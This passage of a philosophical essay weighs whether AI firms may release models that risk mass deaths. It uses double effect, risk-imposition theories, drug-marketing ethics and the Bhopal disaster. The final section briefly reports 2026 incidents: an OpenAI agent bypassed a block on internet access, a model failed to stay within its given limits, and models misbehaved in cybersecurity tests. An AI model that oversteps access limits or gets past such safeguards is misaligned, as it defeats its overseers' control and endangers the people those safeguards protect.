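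Delaney seems right about humiliation, because the contempt is part of what hurts. But a pandemic kills people in the same way whatever those responsible were thinking. He himself says that the lack of intention to kill wouldn't seem to matter much to a civilian near a bombed factory. The example of the cruel remark therefore shows that intention sometimes decides whether an act is wrong, but not that it does so when a firm endangers people.

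### FitzPatrick's reading of the doctrine

FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, thinks the critics have misunderstood what the doctrine tests, so their argument might not apply to it at all. He distinguishes a type of act from a token, which is one particular person's performance of it. Delaney explains that, on this reading, an act is permissible if *somebody* could have done it for a good enough reason, with the harm as a side effect, even if the person who actually did it had a different reason.

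In Delaney's example, terrorists are going to use a plane for an attack. A passenger might crash it into a field to save the people on the ground, foreseeing that everyone on board will die. Suppose that he crashes it into the same field only because he wants to die. On FitzPatrick's reading, crashing the plane was still permissible, because saving the people on the ground was available as a justification. Thomson's pilot therefore only has to ask whether there is a justification for the raid that doesn't rely on the children's deaths, and doesn't have to examine his own intentions.

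One might object that somebody could also have crashed the plane for a terrible reason, and ask why the good reason should decide whether the act was permissible. FitzPatrick could reply that an act needs only one sound justification, as a theorem needs only one valid proof, however many bad ones people have tried. Delaney raises a more serious doubt about whether this is still the doctrine of double effect. FitzPatrick answers Thomson's objection by giving up the part of the doctrine she objected to, and the resulting view is very close to Scanlon's, that a raid with several effects is permissible if it would be permissible as a raid on the plant alone.

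### More specific principles

Nancy Davis (1984) and Alison McIntyre (2001) criticised the doctrine as too general. According to the objection, which McIntyre summarises in her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on double effect, the proportionality condition doesn't explain what makes a reason serious enough. Once someone spells that out for a particular kind of case, the more specific principle justifies the harm by itself.

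When a doctor gives a dying patient a painkiller that might shorten his life, she is justified because he is near death and in terrible pain, and because he or his representative agrees to the treatment. If he would rather bear the pain and live a little longer, she may not give him the drug, even though her intentions would be the same. Consent isn't naturally part of proportionality either, because it isn't a matter of weighing benefits against harms.

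The encyclopedia suggests that the doctrine's history may make separate exceptions look like one principle. If causing a death were always wrong, self-defence, risky surgery and most wars would be wrong. A Catholic theologian who limited the ban to *intentional* killing could allow them all with one rule, though each may have its own justification.

McMahan questions why anyone would replace the doctrine of double effect, a single simple explanation, with a collection of separate ones, some of which seem ad hoc. He admits that if he were designing morality from scratch, he might not think to make intention relevant, but he thinks the doctrine explains too many firm convictions to abandon. Murphy also defends the doctrine and argues that McIntyre overlooks its condition that the act itself not be wrong. But he agrees that people need some other way to find out which kinds of act are wrong.

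Simplicity is an advantage in a theory, but it doesn't help much here. Neither the medical firm nor the profit firm intends anybody to die, so the doctrine's ban on intended harm applies to neither. Whether each firm may proceed then depends on whether it has a serious enough reason for taking the risk, and Davis and McIntyre say the doctrine is vague on that point.

### Verdicts on the two firms

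The two firms don't fully show the disagreement, because neither intends any harm. A third firm is owned by gamblers who have bet that share prices will crash. They release the same model, with the same safeguards, hoping it will cause a disaster. The table shows what each view implies about whether each firm may release the model, assuming that the cures are a good enough reason to take the risk and that making money isn't.

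| View | Medical firm | Profit firm | Gamblers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mangan's four conditions, read strictly | Yes | No | No |
| McMahan | Yes | Yes | No |
| FitzPatrick | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thomson and Scanlon | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The profit firm has difficulty meeting Mangan's conditions because it only foresees the cures and takes the risk for money. This is the least attractive verdict in the table, since it would deny patients a cure because of the directors' motives.

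If the cures were not a good enough reason, every answer in the table would be no. The medical firm's release would be wrong even if its directors were entirely sincere.

Blame is separate from permissibility, and everyone can agree that the gamblers are monstrous. Scanlon thinks that to blame people is to judge that their attitudes have damaged their relations with others, which can be true even when they do nothing impermissible. In an example that Lillehammer retells, a Mafioso pays for a meal only to show off. He acts permissibly because he pays what he owes, but he shows the restaurant owner no respect.

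The profit firm may be like the Mafioso. One test is whether it would have released the model even if hospitals had no use for it. If so, it was willing to endanger people for money alone, and it was just lucky that a good justification existed. A firm that checked that the risk was justified before it went ahead, and then thought only about sales, deserves much less blame.

Scanlon accepts that intentions can affect permissibility indirectly, and one way Lillehammer describes is as evidence of what people will do. The gamblers would look for ways to make a disaster more likely, so their safeguards would soon differ from the other firms'. The profit firm might drop a safeguard as soon as it became expensive. A regulator therefore has good reason to ask about motives even if Thomson is right.

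The other way is through deception. A man who pretends to care about a rich relative's health to get into her will wrongs her by misleading her. The profit firm would similarly wrong patients if it persuaded them to hand over their medical records by claiming that its only aim was to cure them.

### If the critics are right

A firm that endangers people could not excuse itself by saying "We did not intend it", though saying so would not be an admission of anything either. The firm would need the same justification for the danger as a firm with worse motives. Equally, a campaigner couldn't prove a release wrong by showing that the directors were greedy. Defenders of double effect should accept most of this too, since the doctrine also bans disproportionate harm that nobody intended, as *Intention in Ethics* (2006) points out.

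If the doctrine of double effect is false, foreseen harm doesn't necessarily become harder or easier to justify. Someone who thinks intended and foreseen killings are equally serious could relax the rules on intended killing or tighten the rules on foreseen killing. McMahan finds philosophers who take each approach. Jonathan Bennett allows that terror bombing may sometimes be right, subject to the same limits as tactical bombing. David Rodin holds foreseen killing to something like the standard for intended killing, which in practice would rule out almost all modern war. An AI firm that wants the doctrine to be false should consider Rodin's position first, because very few dangerous releases would meet his standard.

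Whichever way the rules moved, the limits on endangering people would need a basis other than intention. The farmer in the pandemic example could appeal to his rights, his lack of consent, or the unfairness of bearing the risk while shareholders take the profits.

Scanlon's test is whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that allowed such releases. The farmer would have a strong case for rejecting it if he got nothing in return for the danger. His case would be weaker if the cures reached him too and the firm had done everything it reasonably could to make its model safe.

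## Does the distinction hold when the harm is only a risk?

In the standard case, the firm's release has a 999 in 1,000 chance of killing nobody, so the farmer will probably come to no harm, whereas the people beside the munitions factory are certain to die. Defenders of double effect therefore have to show that the difference between intending and foreseeing harm still matters when people foresee only a risk of it.

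A person can intend a harm that is very unlikely to happen. A sniper who fires at a man two kilometres away may have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting him, but he is still trying to kill him and fails if he misses. Someone who *intends* only a risk, like the researcher with the toxin, needs people to be in danger but doesn't need anyone to get hurt. Someone who merely *foresees* a risk, like the firm in the standard case or a commuter who might run somebody over on the way to work, doesn't need anyone to be in danger or to get hurt.

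### The child in the burning building

The philosopher Suzanne Uniacke applied double effect to the case of a parent who throws a child out of a burning building. The child will certainly die if left inside and may die from the fall. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Uniacke holds that the parent intends to save the child and only foresees that the fall might be fatal. She notes that the good and bad effects are "incompatible outcomes", because the child either survives or doesn't, whereas in the tactical raid both effects happen.

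The encyclopedia objects that this compares the parent with the wrong person. The fact that he didn't intend the death distinguishes him from a murderer, but the doctrine is supposed to distinguish harming someone as a side effect from harming someone as a means to a good end. He could also intend the *risk* of death without intending the death. According to the encyclopedia, he did intend the risk, for the same reason as the surgeon who performs a dangerous operation. His agency also seems to be direct in Quinn's sense, since he deliberately does something to the child that may kill her. If so, double effect can't explain why he may do it.

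The encyclopedia is less convincing about the risk than about the explanation. By Monge and Hsieh's test, the parent no more intends the risk than the surgeon does, because he would have preferred to throw the child into a firefighter's net. But this can't be what justifies him, because a parent who threw a child out of the same window to win a bet might not intend the risk either. The first parent is justified because the child would otherwise die, so the child put at risk also benefits.

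The burning-building comparison may fit people dying of diseases that AI could help to cure. A patient with an incurable cancer, for example, could reasonably welcome a risky release. But the comparison doesn't fit humanity as a whole, because the healthy farmer isn't already in danger, and the firm would be putting him at risk to help somebody else.

Uniacke's point that a bad outcome can't be a means to a good one it rules out also applies to extinction. A firm can't sell anything once everyone is dead, so extinction can't be how it makes its profits. The firm can therefore be quite sure that it doesn't intend extinction, but it could be just as sure if the chance of extinction were 90%.

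### Is a risk just another bad effect?

Monge and Hsieh treat a risk as a bad effect in its own right, which a company may intend or only foresee. This is a natural way to extend the doctrine, because people object to being in danger even if they escape unhurt, and the traditional conditions already leave room for uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Peter Cataldo, who writes on the Catholic tradition, includes how certain a harm is among the things to weigh under the proportionality condition. A pilot who thinks his bombs might hit a house needs a less serious reason than one who knows they will.

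One way to compare a risk of harm with a certain harm is to multiply the number of deaths by their probability. In the invented figures from the first section, the tactical raid had to save 300 people to justify killing 100, or three for every death. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths amounts to 1,000 deaths on average, so by the same ratio the firm's release would have to save 3,000 people on average.

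Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, calls this approach the multiplicative model and argues that deontologists, who think some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best results, should reject it. In his example, a driver could take a short cut across farmland where children play, but his truck is too high for him to see them. He isn't permitted to take the short cut, even to deliver food to a famine. But at harvest time, when a strict rule keeps the children away, he may be required to. The odds clearly matter here, but Tenenbaum thinks such cases show only that a greater chance of doing harm can't make an act easier to justify, and that this isn't enough to support the multiplicative model.

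He also asks what a deontologist would multiply by the probability of harm. Consequentialists want to produce as much good as possible, so they can average the good an act might do. But if lying is wrong because it is disrespectful, an act with a 10% chance of deceiving someone isn't obviously a tenth as disrespectful as a lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* also notes that this kind of averaging may struggle to accommodate absolute moral constraints.

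Tenenbaum also objects to how the multiplicative model treats tiny differences in risk. Suppose you are about to shoot an attacker when a bystander runs towards the line of fire. If shooting would be wrong, aiming a millimetre further away from her surely wouldn't make it permissible, but the model implies that at some exact point a change that small would. This objection is weaker than the previous one, because anyone who accepts small risks and rejects large ones has to explain how risks become unacceptable as they grow. Tenenbaum concedes that every explanation has drawbacks.

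Tenenbaum proposes instead that killing someone, endangering someone and exposing someone to a trivial risk are different kinds of act, with different rules. He suggests, for example, that people ought not to kill, may endanger others only for the sake of a very significant good, and may impose trivial risks for small goods. The odds are only part of what determines which kind of act someone is performing. Tenenbaum says he is a poor driver and a terrible shot, so he might be more likely to kill a man by giving him a lift than by firing at him from ten metres away. Yet only firing at the man counts as endangering him, even if Tenenbaum does both for the same harmless reason, to make his baby laugh.

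A rule of this sort can cover unintended harm. Tenenbaum says in a note that a person who knowingly kills breaks a rule against killing, even if he merely foresees the death. His argument against multiplying therefore does not make unintended harm easier to justify. It does rule out a claim that a firm might want to make, that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster needs only a thousandth of the justification that a certain disaster would need.

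Tenenbaum's account also affects what a firm can claim to know. He imagines that he owns a llama, Larry, and charges children to pet him. Laura hates it when llamas spit on her, but he knows that Larry doesn't spit, so he lets her pet him. Then he learns that llama saliva would leave her in agony for the rest of her life. He has no new evidence about Larry, but it no longer seems right to say he *knows* she will be safe. Similarly, a firm might test a model enough to know that it won't insult customers, but the same amount of testing would be far too little for it to know that the model won't help anyone make a weapon.

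### Why a right against all risk would forbid driving

People have a right that others not injure them, and it is natural to think they also have a right that others not endanger them. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, supports this with a case of Russian roulette. A man loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping person and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty and the sleeper never finds out. He is unhurt, but he could still rightly say that the man had violated his rights.

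Almost everything people do puts somebody at some risk. As Smith points out, a man who makes toast might start a fire that kills his neighbour. The odds are perhaps one in billions, but a right against *all* risk would forbid making toast, and certainly driving. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem.

David McCarthy accepts that every risk infringes somebody's rights, but argues that a good enough reason can justify the infringement. For example, if you suddenly fall ill and will die without someone else's drug, you may take it without asking. Smith replies that wanting toast is hardly a good enough reason, because a neighbour's rights wouldn't be worth much if it could outweigh them.

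Double effect seems to offer a better way out. A ban on *trying* to harm people, however poor the odds of success, wouldn't paralyse anyone, because a commuter can drive to work every day without trying to harm anyone. Following a suggestion of Thomson's, McCarthy used a similar idea to explain why Russian roulette is worse than making toast. Someone playing Russian roulette intends to impose a risk, while someone making toast only foresees one. Sune Holm defends a variant based on whether the risk to the other person is among the agent's reasons for acting.

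Smith doesn't think intention explains the difference. Suppose somebody offers a man a slice of toast if he will play Russian roulette on his sleeping neighbour. To lower the odds of killing him, the man picks the gun at random from a huge number of revolvers, only one of which contains a bullet. He only wants the toast, but he acts almost as badly as if he wanted to endanger his neighbour. Smith says that a willingness to impose such a risk for a trivial reward "is little better than a direct desire to impose it".

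Smith also reverses the example. A man who doesn't want toast switches on his toaster purely because it might start a fire and kill his neighbour. This is a horrible thing to want, but the neighbour couldn't reasonably break the man's fingers to stop him, and it would be vindictive for the state to punish him. Smith thinks the act is probably permissible and, even if it isn't, nowhere near as bad as the roulette.

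Quinn's distinction between direct and indirect agency deals with the first example better than intention does. If the revolver were secretly a toy, the man would still get his toast, so strictly he intends to pull the trigger but not to impose the risk. But he needs to point the gun at his neighbour, and that is how the neighbour might die, so his agency is direct. A man who simply makes toast doesn't involve his neighbour. The second example is harder for defenders of double effect, because it suggests that a bad intention makes little difference to what people may do when the risk is tiny.

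An AI firm that makes an ordinary release isn't pointing anything at the farmer, so in this respect it resembles the man making toast. But Smith's remark about trivial rewards also applies to the firm. If it accepts a serious danger for the sake of something unimportant, not having wanted the danger is a poor defence.

### Can a firm spread the risk thinly enough?

A simpler answer to the paralysis problem is that people have a right only against risks above a certain size. According to Stockholm University, Thomson held that avoiding paralysis would require such a threshold. Supporters of this answer then have to say where the threshold lies. For the sake of argument, Smith uses 1 in 500,000, which would allow making toast but forbid ordinary Russian roulette.

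The threshold also allows some things it shouldn't. If the man with the revolver chooses at random from 100,000 six-chambered guns, only one of which contains a bullet, his neighbour's chance of dying is 1 in 600,000. That risk is below the threshold, but most people would still think anyone may use force to stop him.

A more serious objection for AI firms is that a per-person threshold lets someone impose a large total risk by spreading it over many people. Smith takes an example from McCarthy, in which a man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he tips it into a pond he shares with one neighbour, the neighbour has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmed. If he tips it into a river, each of a million people downstream has a 1 in a million chance. The risk to the neighbour is above the threshold and the risk to each person downstream is below it, so the threshold view favours the river. But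 if the risks are independent, using the river gives him a nearly two in three chance of harming somebody.

The standard case is like the river on a much larger scale. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths means 1,000 expected deaths, which is the average if the firm could repeat the release many times. Divided equally among 8 billion people, that gives each person a risk of 1 in 8 million, one-sixteenth of Smith's trial threshold. Under that threshold, a firm could impose a risk that killed 16,000 people on average, provided it spread the risk evenly over the whole world.

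A firm could reply that rights belong to individuals, so each person can complain only about their own 1 in 8 million risk, and nobody can complain about the total. Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch take this position about deontological constraints in general. Tenenbaum answers by imagining that there is a virus in his car. If he drives to buy running shoes, the virus will escape and spread around the world until it kills the one person who isn't immune. The risk to each person is about 1 in 7 billion, but he is almost certain to kill someone. Surely he may not buy the shoes. He knows in advance that if the worst happens, there will be a particular victim.

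This is a powerful reply to anyone who divides a risk by the world's population and calls it negligible. But the standard case differs from the virus case. Each person's risk from the release is nearly 900 times greater, yet the firm will probably kill nobody, whereas Tenenbaum is almost sure to kill somebody. In his terms, the firm isn't knowingly killing anyone. Still, a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people is not a trivial risk, so the release looks more like endangering people, which only a very significant good could justify.

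Smith keeps the threshold but measures risk differently. He counts a risk as high if the harm would need no special explanation, however improbable it was. Nobody would be puzzled if a game of Russian roulette killed someone, even with 100,000 guns, because the bullet had to be in one of them. But a neighbour's death from someone making toast would need explaining. On this view, a firm violates people's rights if it sells a weapons-capable model to anyone who wants it and a buyer uses it to kill. It might not violate them if the deaths happened only because several good safeguards had failed in unusual ways.

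The account works well for the revolvers but is harder to accept for large groups. Smith admits that if a high fence and strict penalties kept people away from the river, his view could favour the river over the pond even if the odds were unchanged. He advises anyone who finds this wrong to look beyond individual rights. That seems good advice for catastrophes, since the number of people who might die surely matters as well as what each could complain about.

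A firm can also divide a risk over time. In another of Tenenbaum's examples, he brings his dog to an office where one colleague has a severe allergy. The dog could harm her only if the lift broke down with her and the dog inside, so an occasional visit is fine. Then he gets a job as the lift operator and takes the dog up and down all day. Each trip is as safe as before, but if the colleague falls ill, he can no longer call it a tragic coincidence.

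A firm whose business is releasing models is like the lift operator. If it made 100 releases, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 9.5%. Tenenbaum holds that someone who knows he will repeat an act must justify the whole series, even if each act would be acceptable by itself.

### The standard case and three others

The table compares the standard case with three others. It assumes that the product has 10 million users and that everyone exposed to a risk is equally likely to die.

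| Case | Does anyone intend a death? | Expected deaths | Risk to each person exposed | Chance that nobody dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The standard release | No | 1,000 | 1 in 8 million | 99.9% |
| A product certain to kill 1,000 of its users | No | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0% |
| An attempt to kill one person | Yes | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% |
| A release with a 1% chance of causing extinction | No | 80 million | 1 in 100 | 99% |

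Consent can explain a difference between the product and the standard release, but intention can't, because both have the same number of expected deaths and nobody intends any of them. The Anscombe Bioethics Centre's *Bioethics in Brief* gives the example of a company that sells a life-saving medicine to millions of people, knowing that a very small number will die of rare allergic reactions. According to the paper, selling the medicine may be justifiable, but the same risk might be far less acceptable in an acne treatment. Patients can read the leaflet and decide whether the benefit is worth the risk. A user's risk in the table is 800 times the farmer's, but the farmer isn't given that choice.

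To test whether certainty matters, we need a case without consent. Suppose that a product is certain to kill 1,000 strangers scattered at random across the world. Each person's risk is then 1 in 8 million, as in the standard case. On Tenenbaum's account, selling this product is worse in kind, because the firm knows that it will kill people. Many people would agree, but this shouldn't reassure a firm much. If the firm could exchange the certainty of 1,000 deaths for a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million, it would no longer know that it will kill people, but the expected number of deaths would be the same, and the world might face a disaster too large for its hospitals.

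Intention does matter in the attempt to kill one person, which has a millionth of the standard release's expected deaths but is plainly wrong. For a fair comparison, take a delivery driver who is running late and speeds past a pedestrian, with the same 1 in 1,000 chance of killing him. Both the driver and the sniper act wrongly. But if the driver were rushing a patient to hospital, the low odds would help to justify him, because a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone is much easier to outweigh than a certainty. The sniper can't say that he needs only a thousandth of the usual reason for killing a man because he is likely to miss. (Thomson and Scanlon would accept that the sniper is worse, but not that his intention is what makes his shot impermissible.)

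The distinction between intended and foreseen harm applies to risks, and it gives an AI firm a real advantage over someone who is trying to kill, because the firm can count the low odds of harm in its favour. But it must also count the number of people who might die, and in the standard case that still leaves 1,000 expected deaths. If nothing else justified the release, a regulator who could stop either the release or the sniper, but not both, would have good reason to stop the release.

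In the extinction case, each person's risk of dying is 1 in 100, however many people are exposed. That is 80,000 times the risk in the standard case and 5,000 times Smith's trial threshold. The firm's intentions are the same as before, so they can't explain why this release is so much harder to justify. Some people accept a 1 in 100 risk for themselves, for instance when they agree to dangerous surgery, but a firm that went ahead with the release would be accepting it for everyone else.

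## What must justify a harm that is only foreseen?

A firm that intends no harm still needs a serious enough reason for the harm it foresees, and must look for less harmful ways of getting what it wants. Davis and McIntyre complained that the doctrine of double effect is vague about what makes a reason serious enough. Business ethicists had the same difficulty when they applied the doctrine to medicines that help most patients and kill a few.

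### Drugs that kill a few patients

In *Natural Law and Business Ethics*, Velasquez and Brady (1997) discussed the marketing of medicines from the standpoint of Catholic natural law. According to Masek's *The Doctrine of Double Effect, Deadly Drugs, and Business Ethics* (2000), they concluded that a company may sell a drug with potentially fatal side effects only if the drug also saves lives.

The rule is appealing because it weighs lives against lives, but it would forbid a company from selling a migraine drug that kills 1 in every 100,000 people who take it, however much pain the drug relieved. If a million people took it, about ten would die and no lives would be saved. Masek objects that the same rule would forbid selling cars and alcohol. The Anscombe Bioethics Centre avoids this problem by treating a deadly acne drug as much harder to justify than a deadly life-saving one, without banning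 it outright, but the company selling the migraine drug would still have to decide how much pain relief justifies ten deaths.

Masek thinks free markets are often the best way to make this comparison. On his account, a company may sell a potentially fatal product that saves no lives if it warns its customers. Buyers know things the company doesn't. A woman who spends three days a week in a dark room has more to gain from the migraine drug than a man who gets one bad headache a year, and each of them can decide whether the relief is worth a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying.

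Patrick Tully replied that this makes the doctrine irrelevant. He argued that if a dangerous drug is acceptable because informed adults choose to take it, their choice justifies the sale and double effect adds nothing. Masek (2006), in *Deadly Drugs and the Doctrine of Double Effect*, answered that Tully had misinterpreted him and that the doctrine still restricts how companies may market such drugs.

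The minimising requirement still applies when patients consent. Suppose the company could remove the impurity that causes the deaths for a penny a pill, but doesn't bother. Patients with bad migraines might still buy the drug after reading the warning, because it is the only one that works. They have consented, but the company has broken the requirement. So Tully goes too far if he means that consent removes every restriction, though he seems right that Masek's argument depends mostly on consent.

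### What a market can't weigh

If a dangerous drug is acceptable because patients give informed consent, a firm can't use the same justification for endangering people who haven't consented.

A market can't make up for the missing consent of people who don't buy the model. In the standard case, where a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people, each person's risk of being killed is 1 in 8 million. A customer who knows this might sensibly buy access to get help with her tax return, because the danger to her is tiny. If ten million customers did the same, their purchases would show that the model was worth the risk to them, but not whether it was worth the risk to the other 7.99 billion people.

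Suppose that everyone in the world would accept their share of the danger for $2. The firm would then have to pay out $16 billion, and if it expected to make only $5 billion from the release, it would drop the plan. The release looks profitable only because most of the people it endangers can't send the firm a bill. (In practice, some of them wouldn't agree at any price, and the firm couldn't reach them all to ask.)

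Masek's examples of cars and alcohol raise the same problem, because both kill people who didn't buy them. A warning label on whisky doesn't protect a pedestrian from a drunk driver. If selling cars is acceptable, it must be partly for other reasons. Most pedestrians also travel by car or bus, and may one day need an ambulance. In a democracy, they have some say over speed limits, driving tests and compulsory insurance.

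An AI firm could offer a similar defence if the farmer who has never used a chatbot shared in the benefits and a government that answered to him had set a limit on the danger. Warning him is no substitute, since he can't act on the warning.

### Five conditions for companies

Bomann-Larsen and Wiggen (2004), in *Responsibility in world business*, a collection of essays from the United Nations University Press, rewrote the doctrine for companies. A company that pursues a legitimate goal by legitimate means may cause harm as a side effect under five conditions:

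1. It assesses the risks and consults the people it may affect, both beforehand and while it operates.
2. The harm doesn't serve as a means to its goal.
3. The harm is proportionate to the goal.
4. The company takes active steps to prevent or reduce the harm.
5. It can't achieve the goal with less harm.

The editors see this as a minimum standard, and they care more about holding companies responsible for harm than about permitting it. A company answers for harm it should have foreseen as well as harm it did foresee, and it must be able to justify the harm to the people who suffer it. The editors think a company might justify redundancies in this way if keeping the staff would ruin both the company and the national economy, but they say letting people die would not be proportionate. This reasoning is sensible for redundancies but hard to apply to a 1 in 1,000 chance of deaths.

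One of the contributors, the business ethicist Deon Rossouw, has doubts about applying a doctrine of war to business. A just war aims at self-defence or lasting peace, whereas a business aims to create value and must stay profitable to keep doing so. Unlike an army planning a bombing, a company can ask the people it may harm what they think of the plan. It must also obey the laws of the country where it operates, which an invading army does not.

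Rossouw concludes that companies have a duty to consult. This makes the doctrine more demanding for an AI firm than for a pilot. The firm can't talk to 8 billion people, but it can show its risk estimates to governments and independent testers before a release and give them time to object. This counts as consultation only if an objection could change the firm's plans.

More worryingly, Rossouw thinks that dealing with side effects may reduce a company's profits, but not so much that it threatens the company's survival. This would be wrong as a limit on what the farmer could demand, since no company's survival is worth 1,000 lives. But he adds that a company may have to close or move its operations if it can't find a sustainable way to reduce the harm. A company therefore can't use the cost of precautions to justify operating without them, though that cost can be a reason to leave the business.

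Companies often can't tell in advance whether they will do more good than harm. Patricia Werhane, another contributor, calls this *moral risk*. Someone faces a moral risk if doing good will probably involve some wrong or harm, the outcome is uncertain, and doing nothing is morally risky too. Her examples include two American companies in China, Levi Strauss and Motorola. In 1993 the head of Levi Strauss, worried about human rights abuses, overruled his executive committee and began to withdraw from the company's Chinese contractors. Five years later the company decided to expand there again. Motorola stayed throughout, trained its workers and paid for rural children's education. Werhane says even Motorola can't be certain it did more good than harm.

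She is right that staying out of something can be a mistake. But Levi Strauss could leave China, change its mind and go back. If a firm's model helped to start a pandemic, the firm couldn't undo the harm, so a firm that can't tell whether the benefits outweigh that danger has a much stronger reason to wait than Levi Strauss had.

### Bhopal

The Bhopal disaster in India is the book's most serious test of the five conditions. On the night of 2–3 December 1984, nearly 45 tons of methyl isocyanate, a poisonous gas, escaped from a pesticide plant owned by Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary and killed at least 2,500 people. These deaths were a side effect by the test in *Recovering the Logic of Double Effect for Business*, because a plan to make and sell pesticide would have gone better without the leak. The legal scholar Upendra Baxi, who wrote the chapter on Bhopal, thinks the phrase "negative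 side-effects" is hardly adequate for a disaster on this scale.

Baxi's account shows that Union Carbide's lack of bad intentions did little to protect anyone. Bayer, which also bid for the contract, had offered to produce the chemical only as needed, but Union Carbide planned to store it in bulk. The plant was built in the heart of Bhopal's old city over the objections of a senior official. It relied on an outdated manual warning system, although a similar plant in West Virginia had computerised early warnings. After a small leak killed two workers in 1982, the parent company ordered a safety audit that found alarming faults, but it didn't share the report with its subsidiary or the Indian authorities. The subsidiary later shut down the refrigeration plant to save money.

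Union Carbide argued that the Indian authorities were morally responsible because they had approved the technology and the site and were supposed to inspect the plant. Baxi is one of the company's fiercest critics, so his list of failures isn't neutral. But if even half of it is right, the company ignored safer options and put its costs ahead of other people's safety. The Indian government put the damage at $3 billion and settled for $470 million. Divided among 2,500 deaths, the settlement would come to $188,000 each and leave nothing for the injured.

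Baxi also complains that Union Carbide had a near monopoly on knowledge about how poisonous the gas was, so nobody else could judge the risk. AI firms also know more about their unreleased models than anyone else. Anthropic has behaved much better than Union Carbide in this respect, because it publishes long reports on what its models can do and how they misbehave. But most of the people who decide whether the risk is acceptable will still profit from taking it.

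### Which benefits count?

Cures are the best reason an AI firm can give. They save lives, which can be weighed against the lives lost, so they might satisfy even Velasquez and Brady. But a firm can count only the cures that depend on its taking the risk. Suppose the model in the standard case would help hospitals save 10,000 lives a year. By the three-to-one ratio from the invented bombing raids, the firm has to save 3,000 people, so one year's use would be more than enough. But if another firm is about to offer an equally good and much safer model in three months, the risky release saves only about 2,500 people who would otherwise die, which is fewer than the 3,000 required.

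Profit is harder to assess. Bomann-Larsen and Wiggen accept creating long-term value as a legitimate aim for a business, but not maximising profit regardless of the consequences. Even a legitimate aim may not be important enough to justify a serious harm, just as wanting to get home in time for dinner is a good reason to drive but doesn't justify driving through a crowd.

The moral value of a profit depends on what it does for people. If the firm makes $5 billion and its shares belong to the pension funds of 10 million savers, each saver is $500 better off. That is a real benefit, and many of the savers may need the money. But few people would approve of a scheme that gave each of them $500 if it also led to the deaths of 1,000 strangers, as the release would on average. The firm also can't count investors' returns as a benefit on top of its profit, because they are the same money.

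The firm might reply that its profits will pay for something more important. Suppose it promised to give the whole $5 billion to a charity that could save a life for every $5,000. The donation would save a million people, a thousand times as many as the release would kill on average. This would be a powerful argument if the firm were bound to donate and had no safer way to raise the money. But the argument depends on the donation, so a firm that kept its profits couldn't use it. Similarly, a firm that says it needs money for safety research can count the good that the research does, but not all the revenue that it might one day spend on research.

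It also matters who gets the benefits. Saving 3,000 people in rich countries might justify the release on a simple count, but the release would be hard to justify to a farmer whose local clinic can't afford the treatment. If the firm believes it must be able to justify the danger to the people who bear it, it has a reason to make sure the cures reach them.

### Is there a less harmful way?

Hospitals can use a model to develop cures without everyone else having it. Suppose that a release to hospitals alone would save 9,000 of the 10,000 lives and carry only a tenth of the danger, or 100 expected deaths. Opening the model to the public would then save another 1,000 lives a year and add 900 expected deaths. That step saves barely more people than it kills, even though the public release as a whole seems well worth it, with ten lives saved for each one lost. A firm that uses cures to justify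 a public release therefore has to show that the cures depend on the release being public.

Delay is another way to reduce the harm, but it also postpones the model's benefits. If the model would save 10,000 people a year, each month of waiting means about 830 more deaths. A month of extra testing that halved the danger would avoid 500 expected deaths. On a simple count of lives, the firm should release the model now.

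A defender of double effect needn't accept the simple count, because the patients would die of their illnesses, whereas the firm would cause the other deaths. By the three-to-one ratio, avoiding 500 such deaths is worth giving up 1,500 rescues, so the firm should wait. Reasonable people could choose a different ratio and get a different answer, so a firm that refuses to delay isn't necessarily being greedy.

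The answer is much clearer when the risk is extinction. A release with a 1% chance of killing everyone would cause 80 million deaths in expectation. If a month of testing reduced that chance from 1% to 0.99%, it would avoid 800,000 expected deaths, nearly a thousand times the number of patients who would die waiting. A firm that believes the higher estimates of this risk can therefore hardly ever justify hurrying by pointing to cures, unless it has nothing useful to do with the extra time.

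### Accepting a cost

Michael Walzer thought that proportionality alone was too weak, because an army can nearly always persuade itself that its target is important enough to justify the harm. The doctrine then becomes what he called a "blanket justification". He therefore asked for a *double intention*, to achieve the good result and to reduce the foreseeable harm, even if this requires sacrifice. In her own chapter, Bomann-Larsen adds that accepting such sacrifices is the only way for people to prove that they don't want the harm. "Prove" is too strong, because a company might make a sacrifice just to protect its reputation. But an expensive precaution is still better evidence that a company doesn't want the harm than a mission statement is.

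Suppose the owner of a garment factory knows that a fire could trap the workers upstairs. The factory makes $1 million a year, and a second staircase would cost $200,000. He accepts a real cost if he builds it, but not if he only puts up posters about fire safety. If the factory could never earn enough to pay for the staircase, he may have to close the upper floor or the whole factory, because workers burning to death would be worse than bankruptcy.

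AI firms did make some sacrifices in 2026. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reported that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August and had delayed its largest planned training run until the 28th. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused training again after one of its agents bypassed a block on internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits it was given, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

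These were real sacrifices, since AI companies compete over weeks. But the August pauses came after the firms' own models had misbehaved in cybersecurity tests, so the firms were reacting to a problem that had already appeared. They also had selfish reasons to stop, since a company whose models break into other people's computers can expect lawsuits. Giving up a product that was nearly ready for sale is better evidence, though customers don't want a model that exceeds its instructions either. The precautionary delay to a big training run that Amodei announced in November 2026 may be better still, if nothing forced Anthropic to make it. Its value as evidence depends on how long it lasts and whether Anthropic keeps to it when a competitor moves ahead.

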